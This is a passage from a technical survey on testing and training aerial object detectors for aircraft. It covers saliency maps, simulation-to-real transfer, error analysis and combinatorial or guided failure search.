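Here $A_{k,i}$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $i$, and $M_i$ is the brightness of the map there. The averaging loses detail about where the evidence is, so for small animals in aerial photographs, *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses variants that keep a separate weight for each position.

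These maps are too coarse for distant aircraft. If the feature map has a stride of 32 pixels, an aircraft 14 pixels wide is smaller than the gap between two positions. Enlarging the map to fit the photograph spreads the bright spot over the surroundings, even if only the aircraft affected the network's output.

Another approach hides random parts of the image many times and records how the detection changes. Ben Hassine (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, compared this random masking with gradient methods on a YOLOv11 detector of vehicles seen from above. Random masking gave more faithful maps, meaning that deleting the pixels they marked as important lowered the score more quickly, but each map took 1,000 to 5,000 runs of the network. The gradient methods needed a single pass but often highlighted the wrong place.

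Ben Hassine's maps showed that the detector relied mainly on vehicle roofs, shadows and context. Shadows also contributed to some false alarms, and nearby buildings lowered the scores of some vehicles that the detector missed. Such a map can suggest which cue to test, but it describes only one decision in one image. An engineer cannot tell from it whether the detector would find the vehicle if the shadow or building were gone.

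### When surroundings are good evidence

When an object is only a few pixels wide, its surroundings may be the best evidence of what it is. A grey smudge on a runway, for example, is more likely to be an aircraft than the same smudge on a roof. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) compared recognition of objects in a tight crop and in the whole image. On the smallest objects, people were 4.7 times as accurate with the whole image as with the crop, and a network was 2.5 times as accurate. On the largest objects, the factors were only 1.1 and 1.05. The survey *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022) also notes that context can be more informative than an object that is hard to see.

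But the wrong surroundings also reduce recognition most for small objects. In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), people recognised small objects less well in some unnatural scenes, such as those that defied gravity, than with no surroundings. A network showed a similar effect.

In the airport example, the ground is useful if the ratio $P(\text{ground}\mid\text{aircraft})/P(\text{ground}\mid\text{other})$ is about the same in service as in training. The ratio is likely to stay the same for a runway but unlikely to for a particular shade of concrete. In Shaya's radar images, showing the network the whole image instead of only the square around the vehicle raised accuracy by 2 points in familiar scenes and lowered it by 8 in new ones.

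For collision avoidance, the horizon could be a misleading cue of this kind. In AirTrack's training data, 81 per cent of the targets are above it. Suppose that 80 per cent of the other objects that look like aircraft are below it. For the same faint outline, a network that learned both proportions would put the odds of an aircraft about 17 times higher above the horizon than below it. On flights where half the intruders are below the horizon, the correct ratio would be 4, so the network would miss some aircraft there despite having enough evidence to report them. Tests over calm water, which is below the horizon but has little clutter, could help show how much of AirTrack's difficulty comes from this cue.

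## Does training on simulated images carry over to real ones?

Detectors trained only on rendered images find most of the aircraft in real photographs, but they usually raise more false alarms and fit their boxes less closely than detectors trained on photographs. Adding a small set of real images removes most of the difference. In a test of runway detection, training on rendered night scenes nearly tripled accuracy on real night photographs. There is no comparable result for aircraft in real fog, rain or snow.

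### Why render aircraft?

A team that wants photographs of an aircraft in snow at dusk has to wait for snow and then fly. In a simulator, an engineer can set the weather and time of day and render thousands of such images. The simulator also supplies exact labels, as in AVOIDDS. Labeling by hand is much slower. Rüter (2026) reports in *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images* that outlining everything in an image took 45 minutes on average for one collection of drone footage. Boxes are quicker to draw than outlines, but a detector may need many thousands of them.

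*RarePlanes* shows how much labour rendering saves. Its real part has 14,707 aircraft, labelled by hand in 253 satellite scenes. Its rendered part has 629,551 aircraft in 50,000 images, which a game engine produced from maps and overhead photographs of 15 places. The rendered images are divided equally among five landscapes, such as grassland and tundra, and four kinds of weather: clear, overcast, rain and snow.

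### How a rendering differs from a photograph

Rüter separates differences in appearance (texture, colour, light, sharpness and noise) from differences in content (which objects are in the scene, where they are and how often they occur).

Rendered surfaces tend to be simpler than real ones. For instance, the ground at the *RarePlanes* airports is a flat shape with a texture projected onto it. Shadows can be wrong and edges too sharp. Many renderings also lack random camera noise. Rüter cites earlier work in which a single measure of noise could tell real street photographs from their rendered copies. The missing noise could matter a great deal for distant aircraft, since sensor noise harmed detection most in the AOT-C tests.

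The content of a real scene is harder to copy because airports contain many things that modelers don't think to include. The *RarePlanes* detector trained only on renderings sometimes misidentified snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles as aircraft.

Simulated and real images can also differ in how they are labelled. A program draws an exact box around an aircraft, while a person may leave a margin, and a network trained on one style loses accuracy when the test labels follow the other. Rüter saw this difference in the related task of labelling every pixel of a drone image, where hand-drawn outlines were often coarser than rendered ones.

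The resulting loss of accuracy is the simulation-to-real gap, but researchers calculate it in two ways, as Rüter, Durak and Dauer (2024) explain in *Investigating the Sim-to-Real Generalizability of Deep Learning Object Detection Models*. Let $m_R$ be a network trained on real images and $m_S$ one trained on simulated images, and let $e(m, X)$ be the mAP of network $m$ on test set $X$, which is either real ($R$) or simulated ($S$). Then

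$$g_1 = e(m_R, R) - e(m_S, R), \qquad g_2 = e(m_S, S) - e(m_S, R)$$

The gap $g_1$ is the accuracy lost by training on renderings instead of photographs, so it depends on how many photographs were available. The gap $g_2$ is the drop in accuracy when the same network is tested on real images instead of simulated ones. Measuring $g_2$ requires no real training images, but $g_2$ also includes any difference in difficulty between the two test sets.

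### Real, simulated and mixed training

*RarePlanes* measures $g_1$ on satellite images. The table gives a Faster R-CNN detector's scores on real test images, out of 100 and averaged over five training runs. mAP is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. In the last column, the detector also had to classify civil aircraft as small, medium or large.

| Training images | mAP, any aircraft | AP at IoU 0.5, any aircraft | mAP, three sizes |
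|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 73.3 | 96.8 | 68.2 |
| Simulated | 54.9 | 87.0 | 35.9 |
| Simulated, then about 10% of the real ones | 69.2 | 95.3 | 63.1 |

Training on rendered images instead of real ones lowered mean average precision (mAP) by 18.4 points, but by only 9.8 points at the loosest overlap threshold, so much of the loss came from poorly fitting bounding boxes. Performance fell more on classifying aircraft by size than on detecting them.

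Further training on a tenth of the real images recovered most of the lost performance. The paper concludes that this mixture is nearly as good as the full real set, but it does not report results for a network trained on that tenth alone. The task was easy enough for an AP of 96.8, so a tenth of the photographs might have achieved much of that accuracy without any renderings. The same airfields can also appear in both the training and test sets, photographed on different dates. Van Etten's later detector did better at familiar airfields, so a few real images may be especially useful here.

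One compromise is to keep the background real and render only the aircraft. In *Aircraft detection from satellite imagery using synthetic data*, Everman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) overlaid 3D models of 31 aircraft types on satellite photographs to make 5,000 images containing 27,375 aircraft. This keeps the natural clutter on the ground, but the light on the aircraft still has to match the photograph.

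### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation makes the renderings more varied, even if some of them look unrealistic. The engineer chooses a range for each property of the scene, such as the aircraft's position and texture, the angle of the sun and the place of the camera. For every image, the program draws a random value from each range, renders the scene and calculates the box. If $\theta$ stands for all these values, training minimises

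$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,[\ell(f(x(\theta)),\,y(\theta))]$$

where $x(\theta)$ is the rendered image and $y(\theta)$ its labels. A texture that changes from image to image is no help in finding the aircraft, so training favours features that stay constant, mainly shape. With enough variation, a real photograph may be no more unusual to the network than another random rendering.

For *Analyzing Airplane Detection Performance with YOLOv4 by using Synthetic Data Domain Randomization* (2022), Benseddik, Herbulot and Devy trained a YOLOv4 detector on about 6,500 rendered images of one aircraft model, the Airbus A320, at Toulouse-Blagnac Airport. They varied the aircraft's position and heading, the viewpoint, the time of day and the background, which was either open runway or terminal buildings. In some images they placed the aircraft 70 metres above the tarmac and rotated it through every angle.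 They tested the detector on 3,333 photographs of 100 aircraft models.

| Training images | Precision, IoU 0.5 | Recall, IoU 0.5 | Precision, IoU 0.75 | Recall, IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Simulated, then about 333 real | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| All the real training images | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

After training on simulated images of a single A320, the network found almost every aircraft in the real photographs. Its main faults, as in *RarePlanes*, were false alarms and loose bounding boxes. But the test was easy because most of the photographs show one aircraft filling much of the frame, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would detect a target 14 pixels wide.

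Benseddik and colleagues did not train a network on renderings without randomisation, or on the 333 photographs alone, so it is also unclear how much the randomisation contributed. They say in one place that the network started from random weights and in another that it started from a pretrained model, which had probably already been trained on photographs. The *RarePlanes* detectors started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so "simulated only" rarely means that a network has never processed a real image.

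Rüter describes more direct evidence for randomisation, from an experiment on detecting cars. A detector trained on randomised, unrealistic scenes did better on real street photographs than one trained on carefully rendered copies of those streets, but much worse than one trained on the real photographs.

### Domain adaptation with altered images

Domain adaptation tries to make simulated and real images more alike, either in their pixels or in the features that the network calculates from them. For the pixels, IQT used CycleGAN, which trains two pairs of networks. In one pair, a generator $G$ turns renderings into imitation photographs, while a discriminator tries to distinguish these from real photographs. The other pair does the reverse, with a generator $F$ that turns photographs into imitation renderings. Training rewards each generator for fooling its discriminator. It also penalises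 the difference between a rendering $s$ and the version that has gone through both generators:

$$\lVert F(G(s)) - s \rVert$$

This penalty encourages $G$ to leave the aircraft where it was, so the original box still fits. CycleGAN needs only images of each kind, without matching pairs or labels.

On the *RarePlanes* renderings, CycleGAN made the light warmer and replaced some of the grass with drier ground. The change in ground cover shows that the renderings differed from the photographs in content as well as style. Changing content is risky because CycleGAN can also alter or remove objects that should stay in the image. Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues found in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (2021) that, in street scenes, it sometimes blended cars into the pavement or removed buildings.

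Van Etten tested the adapted images in seven experiments on identifying military aircraft types. All seven used the same 2,086 real training images, cut from larger satellite scenes. The "altered copies" are extra crops centred on the rarest types, which were then rotated, shifted and recoloured.

| Experiment | Images added to the real ones | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 2,086 |
| B | 969 simulated | 3,055 |
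| C | 969 adapted | 3,055 |
| D | 969 altered copies | 3,055 |
| E | 1,938 altered copies | 4,024 |
| F | 969 altered copies, 969 simulated | 4,024 |
| G | 969 altered copies, 969 adapted | 4,024 |

In Van Etten's experiments, adding simulated images to the training set raised the mean F1 score by 1.8 standard errors, and adapting those images made no further difference. Adding altered copies of the real images worked nearly as well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having more examples of rare aircraft types.

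Experiment G did best, with a mean F1 of 0.44 against 0.39 for the best network trained without simulated images. Each score has a standard error of 0.02, so the difference is about two standard errors. Van Etten calls this modest, given how many experiments he ran.

The effect was larger for the rarest types than on average. The F1 score for the MiG-29, the rarest type in the real training images, was more than 20 times as high in G as in D. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the score in D must have been below 0.05, so the network hardly ever identified a MiG-29 correctly. But G had 969 more training images than D, so comparing G with E would have been fairer.

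In *The Unforgiving Asymptote of Chasing Machine Learning Gains*, Van Etten and Hogan report how much work each improvement took. The first round of simulated images brought a 25 per cent gain in about three days of work, and the next 12 per cent took about 30 days. Changing the network's design and training settings brought no gain.

### Runways at night

Adaptation can also work on the network's internal features. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, used a method called CARE, which adds a term to the loss:

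$$\ell = \ell_{\text{detector}} + 0.1\,\ell_{\text{align}}$$

The second term grows with the distance between the features of simulated and real runways, so training pushes the network to represent both in the same way. Unlike CycleGAN, this method needs labelled photographs.

This experiment is the clearest test of whether simulated images can make up for a condition missing from the real training images, though it is only indirect evidence about detecting aircraft. The real training set had 1,000 daytime images from 19 American airports. The simulated set had 10,000 images from 199 airports, rendered in the flight simulator X-Plane 12, and half of them were night scenes. The test set had 200 daytime and 200 nighttime photographs from eight other airports.

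| Training images | AP, real day | AP, real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers at each training step | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, in equal numbers and with alignment | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The network trained on real daytime images mostly failed at night, when a runway is a pattern of lights instead of a grey strip. Adding simulated images to the training data raised its night score by about 28 points, even though the data included no real night photographs. Alignment scored only 0.4 points higher than plain mixing, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 test images. It may have helped so little because there were no real night runways in the training data to align with.

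The best night score was 24 points below the day score. Training on real night images might have narrowed that gap, or aircraft may just be harder to detect at night.

Chigot and colleagues also trained networks on simulated daytime images alone but tested them only by day. A night test would have separated the effect of darkness from that of the 180 airports the simulated set added. Darkness probably accounts for most of the gain, because the extra airports raised the daytime score by only about 7 points when all the simulated images showed daytime.

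### Colour, blur and the choice of network

In experiments at the German Aerospace Center, Rüter looks for the causes of the gap. The main target is a drogue, the funnel-shaped basket that a tanker aircraft trails on a hose for refuelling. The evidence is indirect because a drogue is not an aircraft, but the camera is airborne and the background is mostly sky.

In the 2024 paper, Rüter, Durak and Dauer trained 12 detectors on simulated images, each with 12 combinations of settings. The backbone affected the gap $g_2$ much more than the rest of the detector did. Among the best versions, $g_2$ ranged from 0.7 to 18.0 points across backbones, but only from 6.6 to 10.1 across four detector designs with the same backbone. A small gap does not always mean high accuracy on real images. The network with the 0.7-point gap was 3.7 points less accurate on real images than the best one, and its gap was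 small partly because it scored the lowest of these networks on simulated images.

For the 2026 dissertation, Rüter altered the simulated training images in 25 ways and tested the effect on real images of drogues, countryside seen from drones, and street scenes. Only two alterations improved the median accuracy on all three. One shifts the red, green and blue channels by random amounts, and the other randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Mismatched colour therefore seems to be a common cause of the gap. Both alterations often made the simulated images look less realistic, which suggests that they work like domain randomisation. They may help less with greyscale cameras such as those used for the AOT recordings.

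Motion blur gave the largest median improvement for drogues, 5.8 per cent. The original renderings had no blur, whereas the real drogue moved constantly. But applying all 25 alterations, each with a probability of one half, lowered median accuracy on all three datasets by 4 to 17 per cent.

Rüter also compared training on simulated images with training on real ones. A detector trained on 414 real drogue images reached an mAP of 64.3. The same detector reached 78.1 when trained on simulated images and 82.6 with added motion blur. The gap was therefore negative by the first definition ($g_1$ = −13.8 points without blur). It was positive by the second definition in the 2024 paper, where the same type of detector scored 90.7 on simulated images and 80.9 on real ones.

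Training on renderings probably worked better because the real training images were so alike. All 414 came from one refuelling approach, and the network trained on them often missed drogues that were partly outside the frame. The simulated set included such positions by design. On the countryside images, where the network had to label every pixel as road, building, greenery and so on, training on real images worked better. It scored 67.0, compared with 51.6 at best for simulated images, although the real training and test images showed the same region and some were nearly identical.

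Simulated training may transfer better for intruders above the horizon than below it, because an intruder against clear sky is more like the drogue case, while one against fields and roofs is more like the countryside case. The drogue is an imperfect comparison, though, because at close range it is a far larger target than a distant aircraft.

### Can simulated weather replace real weather in training?

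Developers should probably add more places to their training images before adding more weather. Lindén and colleagues trained a runway detector on simulated images of Lisbon Airport at 14:00 under a clear sky, then changed one condition at a time. Clouds, different hours and tilted views lowered accuracy somewhat. Moving to Paris-Orly lowered it much more, and at Hamad International Airport in Qatar it fell to a fraction of the Lisbon score. The narrow AVOIDDS network also lost more accuracy in unfamiliar places than under unfamiliar clouds.

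Lindén and colleagues then tested simulated training on real video of ten landings at Stockholm Skavsta Airport. Training on renderings before the real images raised AP from 78.5 to 79.5, which was not statistically significant. Because all the landings were at one airport, the real training images already showed the runway in the test. In the study by Chigot and colleagues, adding simulated daytime images raised AP from 58.6 to 65.3 at eight unfamiliar airports.

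Simulation can thus supply places missing from the real images and, at least for runways, much of what a detector needs to work at night. The evidence for simulating fog, rain and snow is weaker. *RarePlanes* includes rendered rain and snow but does not report accuracy by weather. Lindén and colleagues left out fog because their sensor simulation was not realistic enough, and rain because the simulator drew the wrong textures. Chigot and colleagues left snow and fog to future work. It is sensible to add rendered weather to real images from many airports and to keep some real bad-weather photographs for testing.

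### Can simulated tests predict real failures?

Simulated scores are a rough guide to which network is better, but they exaggerate the differences. Among the 115 networks that trained successfully in the 2024 drogue study, those that did better on simulated images generally did better on real ones too. Each extra point in simulation went with 0.87 points on real images for networks with ResNet backbones, and 0.61 points for those with older VGG backbones. The best VGG-19 network beat the best VGG-13 network by 7.5 points in simulation, but their scores on real images were within a point of each other.

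A detector can also fail a simulated test because of the rendering rather than the weather. For example, it may miss an aircraft in fog because the simulated fog is too thick or the aircraft's texture is wrong. A pass can be misleading too, because a simulated night without sensor noise is easier than a real one. ViSafe's real flights and simulation gave consistent results about the horizon, but there were too few real flights to check the simulated weather.

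Researchers can check this by comparing photographs with rendered copies of the same scenes. Krump and Stütz (2023), in *Deep Learning Based Vehicle Detection on Real and Synthetic Aerial Images*, flew a drone over a university campus and rebuilt the site in a simulator, so that each photograph had a rendered copy. They were detecting vehicles, but the same method would suit aircraft. A team could photograph an aircraft in fog, measure the visibility and render the same scene. If the detector missed the aircraft in the photographs and in their rendered copies, the team would have grounds to trust simulated fog at that density and range. If it missed the aircraft only in the photographs, a good score in simulated fog would be no evidence of safety.

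## How can failures be found before deployment?

A detector can do well in each condition alone and still fail when two occur together. Testing every combination thoroughly would take hundreds of thousands of images, so researchers test a selection or use a program to search for likely failures. Many of these tests use generated images, so some apparent failures may be caused by flaws in the images.

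### Sorting errors by type

Scoring by slice, as Smyers and colleagues did on AVOIDDS, shows where a detector does badly. But a low AP in one slice can come from missed aircraft, loose boxes or false alarms, which need different remedies. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, describe a program that separates them. It sorts the errors by how far each wrong box overlaps a true one, then recalculates AP as if the detector had made no errors of one type. With the single class "aircraft", there are four types:

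| Error | How TIDE recognises it | Simulated correction |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced | The box overlaps an aircraft with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Move the box onto the aircraft |
| Duplicate | The IoU is at least 0.5, but a higher-scoring box has already matched that aircraft | Delete the box |
| Background | The IoU is below 0.1 for every aircraft | Delete the box |
| Missed | No correct or misplaced box accounts for the aircraft | Leave the aircraft out of the count |

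With several classes, two further types cover boxes with the wrong label. If $AP_o$ is the score after correcting one type, then that type costs

$$\Delta AP = AP_o - AP$$

Bolya and colleagues give the example of a detector of everyday objects with an AP of 61.8. Correcting the missed objects would add 7.5 points, the misplaced boxes 6.7, the background errors 4.0 and the duplicates 0.2. Correcting each of the six error types separately would add a total of only 22.9 points, although the score is 38.2 points short of 100. The rest of the gain comes only from correcting several types together, because removing false alarms raises the score more once the detector finds more objects.

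TIDE could show how much of the narrow network's loss on the AVOIDDS late-afternoon images came from loose boxes and how much from false alarms. It can also show which errors a remedy has changed. The 2022 paper *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* compares two remedies for poor labels in overhead images. It reports that searching for unlabelled objects mainly reduced misses, while correcting badly drawn label boxes mainly reduced misplaced detections.

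TIDE can misclassify errors on small targets because their IoU is so sensitive to small shifts in the predicted box. Suppose the predicted box for a 4-by-4-pixel aircraft is the right size but three pixels off horizontally and two vertically. The IoU is 2/30, or about 0.07, so TIDE counts a background error and a missed aircraft, although the detector probably responded to the aircraft.

The type of error does not reveal its cause either. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that the errors TIDE labels as misplaced boxes came mostly from the part of the detector that classifies boxes, not the part that positions them. For example, a detector might produce a well-placed box but score it too low, so that only a worse one remains.

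### When two conditions coincide

In an invented example, a detector finds 95 per cent of the aircraft that contrast with the ground and 40 per cent of those that match it. The test set has equal numbers of each combination.

| Recall | Over woodland | Over snow | Both backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark aircraft | 40% | 95% | 67.5% |
| Pale aircraft | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Both colours | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

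Every slice has a recall of 67.5 per cent when conditions are scored one at a time, so the scores don't show which combinations of conditions fail.

In other cases there is a faint signal. Suppose recall is 95 per cent everywhere except over snow at dusk, where it is 20 per cent. If a tenth of the snow images were taken at dusk and a tenth of the dusk images show snow, recall is 87.5 per cent in both slices, and an engineer might conclude that the detector is slightly weak in each.

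In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how often combined changes cause failures in models that answer questions about photographs. For each of 1,500 questions, they altered the picture in 20 ways and the question's wording in 20 ways, then tested all 400 combinations. This is indirect evidence for aircraft detectors because only one of the two changes in each combination was to the picture.

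The two Qwen models answered some questions correctly both unaltered and under each of the 40 single changes. They got 26 to 29 per cent of these questions wrong under at least one combination of changes. They failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of all the combined tests on these questions, so an average would have hidden the problem. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, the models failed about 90 per cent of them again.

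Testing only the most severe combinations also missed some failures. Of the questions that passed all of those as well, 11 to 14 per cent failed under a milder combination. In one case, slight blur and a few altered letters each left the correct answer, "Black", unchanged, but together changed it to "Brown". An aircraft detector that passes in thick fog at night might therefore still fail in a milder combination of haze and dusk.

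### What would exhaustive testing cost?

In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer describe the conditions for testing AirTrack with five categories:

| Category | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | afternoon, sunset, twilight | 3 |
| Cloud | clear, scattered, broken, overcast | 4 |
| Background | low-rise city, high-rise city, small mountains, tall mountains, open fields, industrial area | 6 |
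| Season | summer, autumn, snowy winter, rainy season | 4 |
| Weather | none, heavy rain, snow, fog, thunderstorm | 5 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 1,440 combinations. If a detector fails in a share $p$ of encounters in one of them, the chance that $n$ independent tests show no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. After 300 tests without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Doing this for every combination takes 432,000 tests, 36 times as many encounters as Kapoor and colleagues simulated for ViSafe. A bound of 0.1 per cent would take 4.3 million.

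Even then, some of the bounds could be wrong. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent for all 1,440 combinations, about 71 of them would pass by luck. To be 95 per cent confident in all the bounds at once, the engineer would need about 1,020 tests for each combination, or nearly 1.5 million in total.

The tests also have to be independent, so 300 successive frames of one aircraft count as little more than a single test. One failure in 300 raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

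If only the average failure rate matters, 300 tests drawn at random from the conditions in service are enough to bound it at 1 per cent. But a combination of conditions that occurs in one flight in a thousand has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing among them.

Some combinations rarely occur. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that weather, season and time of day depend on each other. Fog is more likely in the morning and evening than at midday, and snow falls mainly in winter, when the sun is lower. Of the 1,440 combinations, 216 pair a clear sky with heavy rain, snow or a thunderstorm. An engineer could leave most of these out, but that would reduce the work by at most 15 per cent.

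### Covering every pair

A method from software testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of conditions appear at least once. The five categories contain 191 pairs, such as twilight with fog, and each test covers ten of them. Thirty well-chosen tests cover all 191. Thirty is the minimum because the six backgrounds and five kinds of weather form 30 pairs, and each test can include only one of these. Lanus and Freeman (2025) explain in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of categories.

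Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues used this method to choose which pictures to generate for testing image classifiers (*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, 2023). They found errors that appeared only when several conditions occurred together. The classifiers were for everyday objects, so the evidence for aircraft detectors is indirect.

Thirty tests can include at most 30 of the 120 possible triples of background, season and weather, so they would usually miss a failure that occurs only with one particular triple. One test per pair is also too few for a neural network, because a detector may miss an aircraft in one foggy twilight image and find it in the next. In ordinary software, a faulty combination often fails every time. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly say that a single training example of a combination may not be enough to influence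 the network.

In the study by Wan and Wang, 25 pairwise tests found 53 to 57 per cent of the questions on which a Qwen model could fail. The same number of tests found 65 to 68 per cent when the most severe combinations came first, and about 80 per cent when combinations that had caused failures in other models came first. If aircraft detectors also share weaknesses, testers could use one detector's failures to choose which conditions to try first on another.

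### Which conditions belong in the test?

A test plan can only find interactions between the conditions it lists. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) used the *RarePlanes* satellite images of aircraft to find out which conditions matter. They removed certain conditions from the training set, kept its size constant and trained a new network from scratch. They then compared its scores on test images with and without the removed conditions.

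Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if leaving the condition out had no effect.

| Condition | p-value for precision | p-value for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Image resolution | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Season | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Camera tilt | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Landscape and hour gave the clearest results, which fits the AVOIDDS finding that place and time of day mattered more than cloud. The p-values do not measure the size of each effect. They also do not rule out an effect of tilt, since the test may have had too few steeply slanted views to detect one like that in the SpaceNet MVOI building tests.

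Comparing two collections of images can also give warning of a failure before anyone tests the network. In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), Cody, Adams and colleagues trained a network on about 22,000 overhead images from Southern California. The network classified each image as containing an aircraft or not, which is easier than drawing a box around the aircraft. They described the images by 12 measures of colour and brightness, each with three levels. Pairing each of these 36 levels with the presence or absence of an aircraft gives 72 combinations.

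The southern images contained 60 of these combinations and the northern images 67. Eight of the northern combinations were missing from the south, and all eight involved aircraft, such as aircraft in dark images. The network was 93 per cent accurate in Northern California, below the researchers' target of 98 per cent. Only one southern combination was missing from the north, and Lanus and Freeman report no drop in accuracy when a network trained in the north was used in the south. This would be expected from the coverage figures, but one pair of regions is weak evidence for a general rule.

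### Letting a program choose the next test

A guided search uses the results so far to choose the next test. Many searches rely on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested point from the results nearby and also calculates how uncertain each prediction is. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, assume that the correlation between two points a distance $r$ apart is $e^{-r/\ell}$, where $\ell$ sets how far each result carries. After a single test, the variance of the prediction at distance $r$ is

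$$\sigma^2(r) = s^2\left(1 - e^{-2r/\ell}\right)$$

It is zero at the tested point and rises towards $s^2$, its value before any tests.

Moss and colleagues used this model to test a runway detector, so their evidence about aircraft detection is indirect. They varied the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. Their program alternates between testing where the prediction is most uncertain, along the boundary between predicted success and failure, and inside the regions of predicted failure. It favours conditions that are likely in service, and it weights the predicted failures by that likelihood to estimate the overall failure rate.

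*AutoODD* adds a language-model agent to the search. The agent picks one value from each of the five categories, such as twilight, overcast, industrial area, summer and heavy rain. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generates a matching scene, and the program animates it with the recorded track of a real aircraft. AirTrack processes the frames, and the program records a pass or a failure. It then converts the words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar words, and updates a separate Gaussian process for each category.

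Before each test, the program also draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below a setting $\varepsilon$, the program overrides the agent and tests the combination $w$ with the highest value of

$$f(w)\,p(w)$$

where $f$ is the predicted chance of failure and $p$ is how likely the combination is in service. Otherwise the agent's choice stands. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the Gaussian processes choose about one test in ten. The paper is not consistent about this rule, because its discussion of the results describes the override as choosing the most uncertain combination.

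Martin and colleagues first tried the method on a network that reads coloured digits, after removing some digits or colours from its training images. The search worked much better when all the failures shared a digit or a colour than when they were scattered at random.

On AirTrack, the search found failures faster with these overrides than with random ones, and found many more than the agent did without overrides. Letting the agent consult the Gaussian processes itself worked worse than either kind of override, partly because the agent could repeat earlier tests. In a published extract from the search, the agent notes that AirTrack did poorly, especially in heavy rain and fog. AirTrack then failed on the twilight example above.

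These results can guide further testing, but they are not failure rates. The search is designed to test each combination only once, and a detector that fails one time in ten will usually pass a single test. The agent also chooses which conditions to test. If it selects rain and fog more often as likely causes of failure, it will find more failures there, even if the detector performs just as badly in other conditions.

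Using a separate Gaussian process for each category also makes interactions between categories hard to find. In the example of dark and pale aircraft, separate models for colour and background would predict the same failure rate for all four combinations. The agent might notice the pattern, but the Gaussian processes could not reveal it.

### Is the detector wrong, or the image?

Generated images can mislead a test just as simulator renderings can. Metzen and colleagues note that a picture may lack the requested condition, lack the requested object, or look unlike any real photograph. To limit the effect of a few bad pictures, they generate many for each description and use the median score.

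The aircraft tracks in AutoODD's test images come from ground cameras, but AirTrack was trained on images taken in flight, so some of its failures may come from the unfamiliar viewpoint rather than the weather. Placing the same track in a clear afternoon scene with the same background would be a simple control. If AirTrack failed there too, rain could not be the only cause. Checking whether people can find the aircraft in the images where AirTrack failed would also help.

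Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PASS*, a simulator for runway approaches, that a test image needs more than a realistic appearance to be trustworthy. They use the features of a pretrained network to check whether, for example, a simulated coastal airport resembles real coastal airports more than real desert ones. They do not present the result as a safety threshold, and a close resemblance would not show that a detector makes the same errors on simulated and real images.

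### Diagnosing detectors with edited images

Panev, Jeon and colleagues generated a larger set of images for *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*. The target objects were vehicles, so the evidence is indirect for aircraft. Google's Imagen 3 produced overhead scenes from descriptions of the place, season, weather and vehicles, and a second model checked what each picture showed. Some conditions appeared too rarely, so the researchers then had Imagen 3 edit existing pictures, changing only one attribute at a time.

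The finished set has 5,453 images. The researchers used it to test the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and the transformer-based ViTDet, each trained separately on three collections of real photographs. They called a type of scene weak if its AP was more than one point below the detector's overall AP. Urban scenes were weak in all nine tests, industrial scenes in seven and deserts in two.

Panev and colleagues conclude that the diagnosis closely matches real weaknesses, citing gains of up to 13 points in AP after retraining with real photographs of the weak scene types. However, they measured those gains on the generated images. The gains show that real photographs can correct weaknesses found in generated scenes, but they are only indirect evidence that the detectors had the same weaknesses in real ones. A more direct check would be to score the original detectors on real urban, industrial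 and desert photographs and see whether the scene types rank in the same order as they did on the generated images.

All nine tests used the same generated pictures, so their agreement may reflect flaws in the pictures rather than in the detectors. If Imagen 3 draws city vehicles badly, every detector could do poorly on them. Detectors can also be weak in a category that is common in their training data. The paper describes sunny urban scenes as overrepresented in DOTAv2, one of the three training collections, yet detectors trained on it were also weak in urban scenes, perhaps because crowded streets are harder.

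The labels could also hide some failures. Two other models proposed 53,885 boxes, and a person approved 58.5 per cent of them. The person could reject a box but not add one, so any vehicle that both models missed has no label. Missing such a vehicle would not lower a detector's score, and detecting it would count as a false alarm.

The edits change one attribute at a time, but the main analysis groups the images by type of scene and leaves interactions between conditions to later work. The set has about 18 images for each of 304 combinations of scene, season and weather. If a detector made no errors on 18 independent images, its failure rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

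## Which changes to training reduce the failures?

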